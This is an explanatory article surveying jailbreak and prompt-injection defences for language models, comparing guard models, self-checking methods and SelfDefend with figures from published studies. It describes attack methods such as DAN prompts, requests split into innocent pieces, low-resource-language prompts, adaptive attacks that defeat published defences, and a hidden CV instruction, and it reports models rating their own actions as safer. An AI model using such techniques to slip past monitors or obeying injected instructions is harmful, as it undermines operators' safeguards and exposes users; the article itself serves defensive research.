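# Guard models at inference time and robustness training: two ways to defend a language model

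## The two kinds of defence and how they are measured

Guard models and robustness training both protect a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, against people who want it to produce things its developer has forbidden. The protected model, which answers the user, is called the target model. A guard model is a second model that screens the target model's inputs or outputs. Robustness training changes the target model itself so that it resists attacks on its own.

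A target model gets its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, usually with the help of human ratings, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Training the model to refuse is called safety training. It works fairly well on requests in plain words, and Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that current models often resist these better than earlier ones did. It works much less well against a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get the forbidden answer anyway.

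### Why safety training leaves gaps

The usual explanation for why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can competently handle some inputs that it has not been trained to refuse. The researchers used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing.

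Those models are long out of date, but the explanation has held up. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mechanism. A model picks each token to fit the ones before it, so once an answer begins as a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, and the later tokens of a training example teach the model little. Training therefore mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) looks deeper in the network for directions along which the model's internal state can shift from refusing to answering. In all these accounts, the model still has the forbidden ability, and safety training affects only when the model uses it.

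Prompt injection has a different cause. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the user may be entirely innocent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Database software once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by strictly separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models can be fixed this way, because they don't distinguish commands from data internally and only predict the next token.

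### What the attacker can see and do

How effective a defence appears depends on the attacker it faces. NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control. Someone with query access can send prompts. Someone with resource control can alter documents the model reads, as prompt injection requires. Someone with model control can change the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, either through a developer's fine-tuning service or because the weights are public.

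Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights and everything it computes, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Most jailbreak research assumes a black box. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had a chat window but could not see the training data or edit the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Mia and colleagues study agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, so they also let the attacker control outside content. The black-box assumption fails for an open-weight model because anyone can download it, inspect it, and run it without a guard model.

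### One request through a defended system

A chatbot's defences can first act on the user's prompt. A guard model can check the prompt and block it, in which case the user gets a stock refusal and the target model need not run. Alternatively, the system can rewrite the prompt to try to break any trick it contains.

The prompt then reaches the target model, where two defences are possible. The developer may already have trained the model to resist attacks, in which case the protection is in its weights and adds no step at inference time. The other defence is an activation probe, a small classifier that checks the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for signs that the request is harmful. A shadow model can also check the prompt separately while the system holds back the target model's answer.

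The answer comes last, and a guard model can block it or another model can revise it before the user sees it. In an agent, the output may be an action, such as sending an email, and the whole process repeats many times. Mia and colleagues found that a filter can catch the final unsafe response while the agent's planning, memory or tool use has already gone wrong.

In *SoK*, a survey of guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the target model produces a harmful answer. A prompt that gets past the guard does no harm if the target model refuses it.

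### Attached or built in

Researchers draw the line between the two kinds of defence in different places. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into plugin-based and model-based. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides them into external and internal, but its internal group includes methods that don't change the weights, including several that read the model's internal states. *SELFDEFEND* classes circuit breaking as a plugin, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) groups it with defences that train the model.

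A useful way to classify defences is by whether they change the target model's weights. An inference-time defence acts while the system handles a request and leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can replace it without retraining anything. A training-time defence changes the weights, so every copy of them includes it. An activation probe is therefore an inference-time defence, even though it reads the model's internal activations.

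Wang, Wu and colleagues judged some twenty existing methods by four criteria. They argued that a good defence should cover every kind of jailbreak: those that people write by hand, those that a search procedure or another model generates, those that disguise their purpose, and those in languages with little safety training. It should add almost no delay and work with both open models and closed ones, whose weights outsiders cannot see. They also considered it desirable, but not essential, for a defence to explain why it refused.

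Neither kind of defence met all four criteria. Most methods of both kinds handled several types of attack, but typically not the more advanced disguised ones, and a few guards worked only against machine-optimised text. Most plugins added delay because they analyse the prompt in an extra round or wait for the answer, while most model-based defences did not. More than half of the plugins could explain a refusal, at least to some extent, but most model-based methods could not. Most plugins also worked with closed models, whereas most model-based methods needed access to the weights.

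That last failing matters less than it seems, because it affects only a closed model's customers. The company that runs the model has the weights and can train them. The list is also incomplete, since none of the four tests measures how many harmless requests a defence rejects.

### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden answer or action. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an attempt counts as a success only if the answer both breaks the safety policy and addresses the harmful request. A person or an automated system has to judge whether it does, and the choice of judge can affect the measured rate more than anything else.

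Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. Their crudest judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, multilingual attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time. The rate was 2.7% when a language model scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target model and found that 31 translated the request without answering it. Wang, Wu and colleagues relied on refusal phrases for most of their own tests, which can make an undefended model look less safe than it is and exaggerate the benefit of a guard that replaces the reply with a stock refusal.

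The number of tries matters too. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack itself is no better. They also sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times without a jailbreak. According to the stricter judge, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

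Two attack success rates are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate the same thing, with the same sort of requests and the same way of counting attempts, and the judge must measure it accurately. Mia and colleagues add that a guard should be assessed by its gain over the target model's own safety training. For example, if the unguarded model has a 5% attack success rate and the guarded system has 4%, the guard has lowered the rate by only one percentage point (these figures are invented).

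### Counting false alarms

Evaluating a guard model requires two further measures. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Neither is very useful alone, since a guard that flagged every request would have perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

Nor do the two together tell an operator what to expect, because harmful requests are rare. Take an invented service that receives 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The guard catches 18 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the other 9,980, which is about 100 harmless requests. Only 18 of roughly 118 flags are right, or 15%. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

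*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Perfect recall would raise the 15% only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%.

Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network with two break-ins a day among a million log records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore alarms that were usually wrong. With a guard model, the harm depends on what a flag triggers. A hundred false alarms may do little harm if each only triggers a second check by another program, but if each triggers a refusal, a hundred users are turned away.

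A guard usually produces a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which it flags. The fairest way to compare guards is therefore to fix the false positive rate and measure recall. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which describes a guard model from November 2026, reports recall at a false positive limit of 5%. The guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. A DeepSeek model caught only 46.6% of the harmful requests at the same limit, although it nearly tied with the guard on F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The 5% limit is lenient, since on the invented traffic above it would mean flagging about 500 harmless requests to catch 16 harmful ones.

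The false-positive rate also depends on which prompts a monitor receives. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors whose thresholds were set to flag 1% of one collection of harmless prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects are even harder to classify correctly. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes activation probes that blocked most of the harmless requests in a set matched by topic to harmful ones, even though they had blocked few harmless requests on a different benchmark.

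Training-time defences raise no flags, so they have no false positive rate in this sense. Their equivalent error is over-refusal, when the model refuses harmless requests. A guard that blocks what it flags also causes over-refusal, and the user cannot tell which part of the system refused, so over-refusal is the measure to use when comparing the two kinds of defence.

### Why a fixed list of attacks says little

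Many papers test a defence on a published collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that worked on some earlier model. A good score shows that the defence stops those prompts, but an attacker who meets a refusal will try something else. David C points out that there are endless ways to reword an attack to get past a filter for known bad phrases.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tried such attacks on 12 published defences, some based on prompts and others on training. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that mark out or repeat the user's real instructions let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of attacks that an automated search adapted to them. The researchers also ran a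 contest with more than 500 human attackers, who beat the defences in every scenario where the fixed attacks had failed.

The experiment was deliberately harsh. It assumed, as is conventional in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works, and it gave the attacker ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. A casual user will not go to such lengths, and an attacker who must try hundreds of prompts on a hosted service gives its operator hundreds of chances to notice. But a near-zero score on a fixed list does not show whether a defence would hold against a determined attacker or fail within a day.

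## Models that judge their own prompts and answers

The easiest guard model to obtain is the target model itself, because the operator already has it. It can read text and follow instructions, so the operator can ask it whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and block whatever it flags.

### Asking about a finished answer

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea. The target model answers the user. The system then pastes the answer into a fixed prompt with a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains harmful content, and a fresh instance of a language model answers that question. Both instances can run the same model. The judging instance never sees the user's prompt, so a trick in the prompt doesn't reach it directly. The method requires no training.

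The researchers tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each and had both models judge them. GPT-3.5 caught at least 96% of its own harmful answers and raised no false alarms. Llama 2 caught the same share of its own harmful answers, but its false alarm rate depended heavily on the order of the prompt. It flagged 42% of the harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet, when the question came before the answer, and 9% when the question came after. Even with the better order, it flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

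Phute and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the method reduces the attack success rate to virtually zero. That figure is based on the judge's recall on a small set of answers, and they picked Llama 2's harmful answers by hand for being explicitly harmful. They also did not test an attack designed to fool both the judge and the target model.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

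Self-checking helps only if a model can recognise harm that it fails to refuse. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, measured how often this happens. They tested five open-weight models on 500 jailbreak prompts, all from one method that disguises harmful requests. In one test they asked the model whether each request was harmful. In the other they sent the request alone, and a GPT model judged whether the answer was harmful.

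| Model | Recognised the request as harmful | Answered safely | Recognised the harm but gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The larger Llama model recognised more of the requests as harmful than the smaller one but answered fewer of them safely. All 500 prompts were harmful, so the recognition figures show recall but not the false positive rate. A model that also flags many harmless prompts, as Llama 2 did in the 2023 experiment, could still score well on this test.

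Ding and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal states, which differed clearly between plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Jailbreaks shifted the state towards that of harmless requests, and adding a question about safety shifted it back. In two of the three models examined, the question also doubled a measure of how much the model attended to the words of the original harmful request.

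In more recent work, *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate directions in a model's activations that track harmfulness and refusal. One jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while another suppressed the harmfulness signal. In both cases, a strong harmfulness signal appeared once the model was writing its answer, which is a reason to check answers as well as prompts. But a third attack, based on computer code, suppressed both signals in the prompt and produced only weak ones in the answer, which leaves little for a self-check to detect.

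### Making the model act on its judgment

Ding and colleagues turned their finding into a defence called SAGE, which consists entirely of instructions placed before the user's prompt. The instructions tell the model to look for harmful content, open or implied, and for attempts to get around its rules. The model must also break the request into its component tasks and check whether an innocent-looking task contains something harmful. If it finds any harm, it must refuse and give a reason; otherwise, it must help. It does all this in a single pass, without writing out its analysis.

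Across seven jailbreak methods, SAGE cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 5% on Gemma 2, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5 and from 57% to 1% on Llama 3.1. With LLM Self Defense, the rates in the same tests were 25%, 29% and 7%. On DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, SAGE cut the average rate for four attacks from 84% to zero.

The researchers then removed parts of the instructions. Without the part that links judgment to refusal, the average success rate of two attacks on Gemma 2 rose from 0% to 87%. They concluded that a model does not act on its judgment by refusing unless the prompt tells it to. The 87% exaggerates the effect because the researchers measured success by checking replies for refusal phrases. For one of the two attacks, 86% of replies counted as successes, but GPT-4o gave the replies an average harm score of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless)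 to 5.

Later work supports the basic idea but not the near-zero rates. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines how models respond when asked to do an ordinary task, such as translation, with harmful material. Explicit instructions to run a safety check substantially reduced harmful answers there too. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that two published attacks, when combined, defeated SAGE on 67% of harmful requests with Llama 3.1 8B and on 22% with a 70B model. Each attack alone had succeeded on under 5%. According to that paper, the strength of a self-check is limited by the target model's tendency to act on its own verdict. *SDGO* (2025) tries to strengthen this tendency by training the model with its own judgments of harm as the reward.

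### A one-token verdict after the answer

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the target model add one token to the end of its answer, either "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the system discards the answer and shows a stock refusal. This check takes very little extra computing because the model still holds the intermediate results from processing the prompt and answer in memory.

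An ordinary model does not produce such a verdict, so the researchers fine-tuned it on two sets of examples. With 1,000 ordinary instructions, the model learned to give its usual answer followed by "safe". The other set started from 100 harmful instructions and proceeded as follows:

1. An optimisation procedure slightly alters the instruction's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It looks for changes that produce both a harmful answer and a false "safe" verdict.
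2. The model answers the altered instruction.
3. An automatic check decides whether the attack worked. If it did, the correct verdict is "harm", and if the model refused, the correct verdict is "safe".
4. The model trains on the answer with the correct verdict attached.

Training minimises the sum of the errors on the two sets:

*L* = *L*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ + *L*ₐₔᵥₑᵣₛₐᵣᵢₐₗ

The training needs both terms. The model answered none of the harmless test prompts when trained without the ordinary instructions, and it was no safer than before when trained without the altered harmful ones. STShield is a training-time defence because this training changes the target model's weights, even though its verdict works like a guard's.

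Wang and colleagues tested five automated attacks with 50 harmful instructions. On Llama 2 7B, the attacks succeeded 6% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% to 12% of the time with STShield, although one attack's success rate rose from 6% to 10%. On Vicuna 13B, another open-weight model, the attacks succeeded 18% to 34% of the time with STShield.

These rates again depend on a check for refusal phrases, and so did the labels on the training examples. The model may therefore have learned partly to report whether its answer was a refusal, which is easier than judging whether the answer is harmful. A GPT-4 judge gives better evidence. By its judgments, the five attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 6% to 50% of the time without a defence and 0% to 6% of the time with STShield. The training did not make the model refuse ordinary prompts more often, but it slightly lowered the quality of its answers.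 Vicuna's score on a general benchmark fell from 6.54 to 6.24 out of 10.

### A grade before the answer

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the user's prompt by reading a model's logits, the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. Logits show how close the decision was, which a yes-or-no reply does not. By default, the target model itself does the grading.

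The system puts the prompt into two grading requests. One asks how malicious the prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asks how benign it is. Each request includes example prompts with scores, which show the model what the numbers mean. The system reads the logits for the 101 possible numbers, turns them into probabilities and keeps the 20 likeliest, rescaled to add up to 1. If *p*ᵢ is the resulting probability of the number *i*, the grade is the average

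Σ *i* · *p*ᵢ

With *m* as the grade for malice and *b* as the grade for benignness, the final score is

*s* = ½*m* + ½(100 − *b*)

and the system blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50. In an invented case with *m* = 80 and *b* = 30, the score is 40 + 35 = 75, so the target model never answers.

SelfGrader doesn't change any weights, but it needs good examples and access to the logits, which a closed model's customers may not have. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write the examples and then checked them by hand. Removing the examples raised the share of jailbreak prompts that passed the guard from 2.5% to 70%. Using only the malice grade raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 29%, and using only the benignness grade let 48% of jailbreak prompts through.

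The main test used six kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B. SelfGrader reduced the average attack success rate from 10% to 0.1%. The target model was already refusing most of these attacks, so the share of prompts that passed the guard, 2.5%, is a better measure of the guard. The guard did worst on prompts in Bengali, letting 12% through. An automated search that targeted the guard's decision failed, but the researchers warn that future attacks may manipulate the grading prompt or the logits.

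They also prove that, with enough suitable examples, the malice grade is very likely to fall within a certain distance of the ideal grade. That distance includes the model's own grading error multiplied by 100, the width of the scale, so the guarantee is weak where the model judges poorly.

### A judge with the same weaknesses

If a model checks its own prompts and answers, the operator doesn't have to train, store or update a separate guard model. The model may also understand more than a separate guard, which is usually smaller than the model it protects. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, found that ordinary chat models, when asked whether a text was harmful, judged machine-optimised attacks better than Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta had trained for the purpose.

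The same experiments show the danger of using one model both to answer prompts and to judge them. An attack optimised only against Vicuna 7B succeeded 95% of the time. Every chat model the researchers tried as a judge, including Vicuna itself, reduced this to near zero, whereas commercial moderation services helped much less, and some barely helped. The researchers then optimised an attack against Vicuna as both target and judge. When the judge saw only the prompt, 59% of attempts succeeded, compared with 61% without a judge. When it saw both the prompt and the answer, 49% succeeded. With GPT-4 as the judge instead, the same attack succeeded 1% of the time, and the best attack they found against that pairing succeeded 10% of the time.

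GPT-4 had the advantage of being a stronger model, and the attack had not been optimised against it. Self-checking still made the attacker's task harder. Text that had to fool Vicuna as both target and judge was less effective against the target, so its success rate without a judge was 61% rather than 95%.

A model may also rate its own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, the chance that working code scored higher than faulty code fell from 99% to 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply. Neither telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code nor having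 it reason more made much difference.

LLM Self Defense largely avoids this problem because it judges the answer in a fresh prompt. STShield gives its verdict directly after the answer and reuses memory to save time. Khullar and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut. However, they tested models without special training for the task, so STShield's training may reduce the bias.

### How long the user waits

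A chatbot normally shows its words as it produces them, but LLM Self Defense and STShield check the finished answer, so the user must either wait for the whole answer or risk seeing text that the system then withdraws. STShield adds only about 0.02 seconds of computing to an answer that takes 1.73 seconds, but this doesn't include the user's wait to see any text, which grows with the length of the answer.

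LLM Self Defense also has to run a model a second time. Ding and colleagues measured 14.4 seconds per request for LLM Self Defense on Llama 3.1 and 5.6 seconds for SAGE. Half of their test requests were attacks, which SAGE can refuse in a sentence, so its speed advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic.

SelfGrader finishes its check before the target model starts answering, so the answer can be displayed normally. The check took 0.77 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' tests, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds the target model needed to answer. SelfDefend shortens this kind of wait by having a second instance check the prompt while the target model answers.

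## SelfDefend: a second model that checks each prompt in parallel

SelfDefend sends every prompt to two models at once. The target model starts to answer while a shadow model checks whether the prompt is harmful, and the user sees nothing until the check finishes. Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed the design in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024), after a few manual tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one example each of three kinds of jailbreak and a harmless sentence. Wang, Wu and colleagues published the full version, with much larger experiments, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

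### The borrowed idea

The design takes its name from the shadow stack, a defence for ordinary software. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards. An attacker who feeds the program too much data can sometimes overwrite that address and control what runs next. A shadow stack keeps a protected second copy of the address. The system compares the two copies before the function returns and stops the program if they differ (*Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*, 2024).

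The analogy is loose because a shadow stack only has to compare two copies of an address, whereas a shadow model has to judge what a text means and can get it wrong. A shadow stack also depends on protecting its copy from the attacker, which Burow, Zhang and Payer (2018) discuss in *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks*. A shadow model isn't isolated in this way, because it has to read the attacker's prompt.

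What SelfDefend does borrow is the arrangement, in which a second process runs beside the main one and can stop it. It handles a request as follows:

1. The system sends the user's prompt to both models.
2. The target model answers as usual, but the system stores its words instead of showing them.
3. The shadow model receives the prompt inside a fixed detection prompt. It must either name something harmful or output "No".
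4. If the output is "No", the system releases the stored words and shows the rest as the target model writes them.
5. Otherwise, the system shows a refusal that includes the harmful part the shadow model named.

The shadow model can be a second instance of the target model or a different model altogether. An attack has to get past both.

### Two detection prompts

Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote two detection prompts. The direct prompt asks the shadow model to copy any part of the text that might violate its safety policies or be an attempted jailbreak. The intent prompt asks it to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then decide whether that summary violates its policies. The intent prompt includes two worked examples, one harmful and one harmless.

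The 2024 proposal used only the direct approach. Wu and colleagues assumed that every jailbreak must contain the harmful request somewhere, so a model could find it and point to it. They argued against analysing intentions because a long prompt with mostly innocent aims might hide a harmful one. But some attacks contain no harmful passage to copy out. DrAttack, for example, splits a request into pieces that look innocent separately. The intent prompt is meant for such attacks.

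### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their own shadow models

In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each served as both target and shadow. Wang, Wu and colleagues used ten attacks. One, known as DAN, was a set of 1,000 prompts built from jailbreaks that people had shared online. Three attacks optimised the text automatically, three had another model write the jailbreak, and two, DrAttack and Puzzler, disguised the request. The last was a set of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, a language in which models have had little safety training. To see how the defence affected ordinary use, they also sent 805 harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

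The averages below give each of the ten attacks equal weight.

| Target and shadow | Detection prompt | Average attack success | DrAttack | Bengali prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 65% | 78% | 39% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 60% | 78% | 37% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 24% | 71% | 20% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | None | 32% | 74% | 8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 5% | 4% | 1% | 94.6% |
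| GPT-4 | Intent | 9% | 13% | 2% | 97.0% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 as a shadow model flagged only 12% of the attack prompts on average and none of the DrAttack prompts, while GPT-4 flagged 93%. The direct prompt depends on the model's own ability to spot harm, while the intent prompt leads a weaker model through the reasoning. GPT-3.5 still missed most DrAttack prompts with the intent prompt.

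The design relies on a model being better at recognising a harmful prompt than at refusing it. That was usually true in these tests, but not for Bengali. GPT-4 with the direct prompt let 14% of the Bengali prompts through, while GPT-4 without a guard gave harmful answers to 8% of them.

### A small model trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Running GPT-4 on every prompt is expensive, and other companies may not want to send their users' prompts to OpenAI. The researchers therefore trained Llama 2 7B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts, a technique called distillation. They took the opening message from each of 38,961 conversations, released by Anthropic in 2022, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from AI assistants. GPT-4 judged every message with both detection prompts, which produced two sets of examples. The researchers trained a separate shadow model on 80% of each set.

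If *x* is a message, *P*[*x*] is the message inside the detection prompt and *y* is GPT-4's reply, training maximises

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *P*[*x*], *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the total log-probability that the small shadow model assigns to the tokens of GPT-4's replies, so the shadow model learns to reproduce the quoted passage or the summary as well as the verdict. SelfDefend is still an inference-time defence because the training changes only the shadow model, not the target model.

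The researchers tested the two tuned shadow models with six target models and the same ten attacks.

| Target model | Attack success: no shadow | Direct | Intent | Harmless prompts answered: no shadow | Direct | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 15% | 13% | 97.7% | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 11% | 9% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 6% | 5% | 97.1% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
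| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 12% | 12% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54% | 13% | 12% | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 12% | 11% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.4% |

The intent version was at least as good on average for every target model, and it reduced the share of harmless answers by less than one percentage point, compared with about three for the direct version.

The paper's abstract describes the tuned models as matching GPT-4 in the shadow role. When GPT-4 was also the target, this was true for the intent prompt, where the average attack success rate was about 9% with either shadow model. With the direct prompt, the rate was 11% for the tuned model and 5% for GPT-4. The tuned model matched GPT-4 less closely on disguised requests than on plain ones, and much of the difference came from two attacks. It let through 26% of the DAN prompts, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4, and 71%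 of the DrAttack prompts, compared with 5%.

Both tuned models did poorly on Bengali, which is unsurprising since all their training messages were in English. On their own, the direct version let through 71% to 75% of the Bengali prompts and the intent version 57% to 62%. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate for Bengali fell only from 39% to 30% with the direct version and to 26% with the intent version. The rate was much lower on GPT-4, but GPT-4 was already refusing most of these prompts.

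The researchers also checked whether the shadow model flagged prompts for the right reason by measuring how closely the part it named resembled the original harmful instruction (higher scores mean greater similarity). For DAN prompts against Llama 2 7B, the named part scored 0.93 with the direct version, while the full jailbreak scored 0.69. For DrAttack, the named part scored 0.79 with the direct version and 0.86 with the intent version. These scores cover only the attacks that the shadow models caught. Naming the harmful part could also help attackers, who learn which words got the prompt flagged.

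### Comparison with seven other defences

The researchers compared SelfDefend with seven other defences. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The others were a filter for garbled text; SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of a prompt; ICD, which adds a sample refusal to the prompt; and SafeDecoding, which makes refusals more likely as the model writes. They report that SelfDefend did best in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and target model.

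That count favors SelfDefend because its figures include the target model's own refusals, whereas the Llama Guard figures cover only the guard's verdicts. A fairer comparison uses only the shadow models' verdicts. On average across the ten attacks and four of the target models, the original Llama Guard let through 66% of attack prompts, Llama Guard 2 41% and Llama Guard 3 26%. The direct shadow model let through 22% and the intent shadow model 18%.

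The intent model's lead over Llama Guard 3 is modest but real, because it also passed slightly more of the harmless prompts (over 99%, compared with 98.6%). The direct model passed about 97%, so its four-point lead on attacks came with more false alarms. Llama Guard 3 was clearly better than both on the Bengali prompts, letting through 38%.

The filter for garbled text caught nearly all the prompts from one optimisation attack and none from the other nine attacks. SmoothLLM and ICD did well in a few cases but failed almost completely against Puzzler on several target models.

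An operator can also run both shadow models and block a prompt if either flags it. With GPT-4 as the target, this reduced the average attack success rate to 6%, compared with 11% for the direct version alone and 9% for the intent version alone. GPT-4 answered 94.5% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than with the direct version alone.

### How long the user waits

The main practical argument for SelfDefend is speed. Wang, Wu and colleagues define the extra delay as

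Δ*d* = *d*ₜₒₜₐₗ − *d*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ

where *d*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the time the defended system takes and *d*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ is the time the target model takes by itself. If a guard checks a harmless prompt before the target model starts, the extra delay is the whole length of the check. If the two run in parallel, the slower one sets the total, so the extra delay is

max(0, *T*ₛₕₐ𝒹ₒw − *T*ₜₐᵣgₑₜ)

where *T* is the time each model needs to finish.

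When each GPT model served as its own shadow model, over 95% of harmless prompts had no extra delay in three of the four configurations. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, the figure was about 80%. The tuned shadow models were faster. With Llama 2 7B as the target, their average extra delay on harmless prompts was about zero for the direct version and 0.008 seconds for the intent version. Delays were longer on attack prompts, partly because a target model that refuses in a sentence can finish before the shadow model does.

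Averaged over the ten attacks and the harmless prompts, the extra delays were as follows.

| Defence | Source of any delay | Mean extra delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, direct | Check in parallel with the answer | 0.032 |
| SelfDefend, intent | Check in parallel with the answer | 0.077 |
| ICD | Longer prompt | 0.056 |
| Filter for garbled text | Check before the answer | 0.168 |
| Llama Guard | Check before the answer | 0.510 |
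| Llama Guard 2 | Check before the answer | 0.256 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Check before the answer | 0.285 |
| SafeDecoding | Second model running during the answer | 0.869 |
| SmoothLLM | Several answers to each prompt | 21.8 |

SelfDefend's advantage over Llama Guard comes mostly from running in parallel with the target model. The researchers made the target model wait for Llama Guard, but an operator could run Llama Guard in parallel too, as the researchers did in a later test of attacks on the whole system.

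The measure also misses part of the wait. Users most notice the time before the first word. Suppose, with invented figures, that a target model produces its first word after 0.3 seconds and finishes after 6 seconds, and a shadow model needs 0.5 seconds to output "No".

| Arrangement | First word appears | Answer complete | Extra delay as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.3 s | 6.0 s | – |
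| Check, then answer | 0.8 s | 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.5 s | 6.0 s | 0 s |

In the parallel arrangement, the user waits 0.2 seconds longer for the first word even though the extra delay is zero. The difference matters more with the intent prompt, because the shadow model must write a whole sentence before it can output "No". If that took 1.5 seconds, the first word would appear 1.2 seconds late and the extra delay would still be zero. The published figures therefore probably understate the wait most for the intent prompt, which also gave better protection.

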